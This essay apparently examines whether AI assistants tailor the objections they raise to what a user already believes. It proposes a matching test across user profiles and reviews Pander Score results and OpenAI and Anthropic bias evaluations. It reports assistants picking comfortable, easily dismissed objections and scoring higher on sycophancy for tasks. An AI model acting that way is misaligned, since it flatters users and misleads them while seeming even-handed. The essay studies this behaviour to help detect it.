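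Removing the user's beliefs from the question may be the harder problem. In the disputes, the models rarely consulted a blind copy without being told to, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. In the race and gender experiment, GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned either attribute to its copy, but up to a third of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. Opinions are harder to remove than pronouns because they can be part of the question. If a user asks why so many philosophers overrate the Repugnant Conclusion, an assistant that removes the opinion will answer a question the user didn't ask.

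Christian and Mazor studied one-word verdicts, so their results don't show how well a blind copy would choose objections. Newer models may also be better at following an instruction to ignore the user than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But a copy that never receives the user's beliefs can't fit its list of objections to them, whichever model is used.

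### Asking the same question as different people

Outsiders can check whether an assistant's choice of objections depends on the user by asking it the same question, word for word, under several user profiles and comparing which objections appear. They don't need access to the assistant's internal workings. If the question is about the total view, one profile might include a stored conversation in which the user accepted the Repugnant Conclusion. A second might describe a user who favours the total view but finds that conclusion hard to accept, a third might describe a user who rejects the view, and a fourth would be blank.

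An assistant's answers vary between attempts, so a single pair of replies proves little. Suppose the torment objection appears in 40 out of 100 replies to the blank profile and 15 out of 100 replies to the user who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The 25-point difference is about four times its standard error, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

Researchers have already built most of the parts of a matching test. Conlon and Schwardmann's fixed list of considerations shows how to record which points a reply raises. The Pander Score shows how to vary the user's attitude while holding a claim constant, and a matching test would face some of the same problems. Botas and colleagues had two models screen every Pander Score prompt for new evidence, because responding to evidence isn't sycophancy. They also used two different models to write the prompts, and found that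 every assistant they tested scored between 8 and 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's. Researchers who relied on a single writer for a matching test could therefore mistake a quirk of the prompts for a property of the assistant.

The test should include tasks as well as questions. Claude Fable 5's Pander Score was about zero on questions but 19 on tasks, and the flagship models' scores on tasks ranged from 17 to 70. A student who asks for help with an essay defending the total view might get more comfortable objections than one who asks whether the view is true.

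Some differences between profiles are harmless. If a user has explained at length why they accept the Repugnant Conclusion, an assistant that skips it and raises a different objection is being considerate. The matching test shows that the assistant tailored its selection, but not whether the tailoring helped or hurt.

### Measuring whether an objection is easy to dismiss

To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs to know how much each objection moves people like the user. The table uses invented numbers for two people who favour the total view, one who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion (RC) and one who finds it troubling. Each assistant raises one objection, and the numbers in brackets are how much the person's confidence falls as a result.

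| Assistant | User who accepts the RC | User troubled by the RC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the easier objection for each user | RC (2 points) | Torment (10 points) |
| Always picks the most famous objection | RC (2 points) | RC (15 points) |
| Picks the harder objection for each user | Torment (12 points) | RC (15 points) |

Counting the objections or asking philosophers to rate them would not distinguish these assistants. The matching test picks out the middle assistant, the only one that treats both users alike. Only the falls in confidence show that the first assistant protects its users' views and the third challenges them.

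These figures would have to come from people who share the user's relevant beliefs. Supporters of the total view who accept the Repugnant Conclusion could report their confidence, read one randomly assigned objection or an unrelated text, and report their confidence again. Asking them only how strong the objection seemed wouldn't be enough, because Velez and Liu's participants rated opposing arguments on their core issues as weak, yet a civil rebuttal still weakened their convictions. Researchers could also ask whether people had met the objection before and how they would reply, which would help distinguish an objection someone has already answered from one they don't understand.

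Collecting such ratings would require large samples. If changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 250 people per objection to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two objections. Finding 250 people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion would be difficult. Common political views would be much easier to study, so a developer could start with those.

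### What developers promise and what they measure

Several published rules come close to requiring blind selection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On topics with multiple perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position. In ChatGPT, personalization may not override this rule, although users can explicitly ask for something else. An opinion the assistant remembers from earlier chats should therefore not change which arguments a user sees.

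The rules apply more clearly to deliberate steering than to a habit acquired in training. An assistant that learned to give comfortable objections because users rated them highly would have no agenda in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's honesty rule also covers omissions, but only when the assistant deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant could also follow the wording of the rule about strong arguments by giving our user the Repugnant Conclusion. This version of the *Model Spec* dates from October 2025, when OpenAI said that its production models didn't yet fully reflect it. The company's summaries of two later updates, the most recent in August 2026, mention no change to these rules.

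OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test for this kind of problem. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model looked for five kinds of bias, including "asymmetric coverage", in which a reply emphasizes one perspective or omits others. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common kinds, and bias appeared mainly in response to charged questions. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier models.

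This test varies the user's apparent politics, but it also changes the question. On the US border with Mexico, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers to those questions would contain different points even if the same person asked both. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure covers all responses, including recipes and code, so it doesn't show how often people who ask about politics get a one-sided answer.

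Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as one for an argument supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an argument supporting a Republican health policy. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides evenly in 95% of pairs, close to the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

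Anthropic separately measured whether replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of replies, even though many prompts asked for a one-sided essay. The graders looked for caveats and counterarguments, including sentences with "however" or "although", so an objection the user had answered years ago would count in full. The main score, for even-handedness, can also miss substance. Anthropic reports in its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request.

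The prompts in this test vary which side the user wants help with, and some reflect how people with different leanings might phrase a request. The test doesn't pair the same question with different user beliefs, and each conversation is a single exchange. A model could therefore score 100% and still choose different objections for two users if it remembered their earlier conversations.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, but doesn't test anything on users with different beliefs. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals and promises to be open about the gaps. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, which quotes the document, thezvi reports that Anthropic thinks honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person, partly because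 of Claude's influence on society. The same reasoning applies to choosing objections. A model that always picks easy objections could mislead millions of people, each in a different way, compared with the few hundred students misled by a lecturer with the same habit.

Both companies could run a matching test with little new tooling. OpenAI already says that a reply should cover a topic neutrally however slanted the prompt is, and it has a grader that checks for omissions. It would need to keep each question the same, add the user's politics to the model's memory, and record which points appeared in the replies.

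### When a blind list serves the user badly

In the population ethics example, choosing an objection without knowing what the user believes may fail completely. A model asked for the main objection to the total view will probably name the Repugnant Conclusion, which our user can already answer. This problem is probably common, because supporters of a view have had the most opportunity to answer its most famous objections.

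Raising more objections makes it more likely that a user hears one that troubles them. Suppose half of the people who favour the total view have an answer to the Repugnant Conclusion and a tenth have an answer to the torment objection. If the assistant raises only the Repugnant Conclusion, half of them will be untroubled. If it raises both, at most a tenth will be, because they would need an answer to each. The assistant could also rank objections by how much they trouble the view's supporters on average, instead of by fame. This is still user-blind, because everyone who asks about the total view gets the same list.

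Neither change guarantees that the list includes an objection to the user's focal belief, the one their attitude depends on. An assistant that knows the user could look for that objection, which might test the view better than any general list.

But this would also give the assistant more influence over what the user believes. The objection that moves a person most may not be the best one, and may work by exploiting a gap in their knowledge or a fear they once mentioned. The assistant would also be deciding whose views to test this hard. If it searched for the most persuasive objection to conservative positions but gave only the usual objections to liberal ones, it would shift opinion in one direction even if every argument it gave was sound.

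Blind selection is easier to verify, because an assistant passes the matching test if its objections don't change with the user's profile. An assistant that tailors its objections will fail the test whether it does so to challenge users or to please them, and telling the two apart requires the costly ratings described above. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to disconfirm their guesses. But random examples could expose almost any wrong guess in that puzzle, whereas a random objection to the total view might be trivial.

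Developers have been wary of assistants that challenge people uninvited. One of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude on since early 2024 includes the sentence "I believe it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives." OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows most persuasion when the user requests it. In its example, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind, and the assistant should argue for taxes.

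A compromise is to let the user do the tailoring. The assistant shows a short list of objections, ranked before it knew anything about the user, and asks which ones they have already answered. If our user crosses out the Repugnant Conclusion, the assistant moves on to the next objection in the ranking. The user therefore knows whenever their beliefs have removed an objection. Someone determined to keep their view could cross out the whole list, but they would at least have read it. For users who want a harder test, the assistant could offer to look for the objection most likely to trouble them. Offering both approaches seems better than relying on either alone, though no experiment has compared them.

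### Short lists of familiar arguments

Whether or not a model knows what the user believes, it can list only the objections it comes up with. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by five models with essays people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times*. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay in the same group and debate made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

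One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically replied that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. The nine human writers also argued, among other things, that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures and that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument for each model, which would leave out the model's more unusual answers. When they asked for varied essays, which is closer to asking for a list of objections, the typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 73.9%. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer.

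Using several models from different companies to draw up the blind list would help, but the list would still tend to miss unusual objections. Many of these may be unusual because they are weak, but they may also be the only ones that could change the mind of a user who has already answered the standard objections. If every assistant gives everyone the same few objections, more users will also learn to answer them, and the list could become easy to dismiss.

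Telling the model about the person doesn't solve this either. In another condition, Kim and colleagues gave the models a human writer's main argument, an anonymized biography and a description of their tone, then asked for an essay from that person's perspective. The supporting arguments became only somewhat more varied. Even an assistant that tried to find the most telling objection for our user might give the standard ones.

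Users also have to pay attention to the objections they get. The multi-persona debate system built by Shi and colleagues resembles a blind list, because the range of views it shows doesn't depend on the user. In a complete reanalysis from September 2025, eye-tracking showed no significant increase in attention to opposing views, and participants did not shift away from their prior beliefs. The debates did provide some buffer against bias from individual participants' habits of thinking. The reanalysis replaced the researchers' original finding that the debates reduced confirmation bias and loosened people's convictions.

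These results suggest that adding more voices to a balanced answer won't necessarily make people read the ones they disagree with. If our user skims past the torment objection on a blind list, their view will persist just as if the assistant had left it out. The results don't show that opposing views have no effect, because the search system used for comparison also presented both sides.
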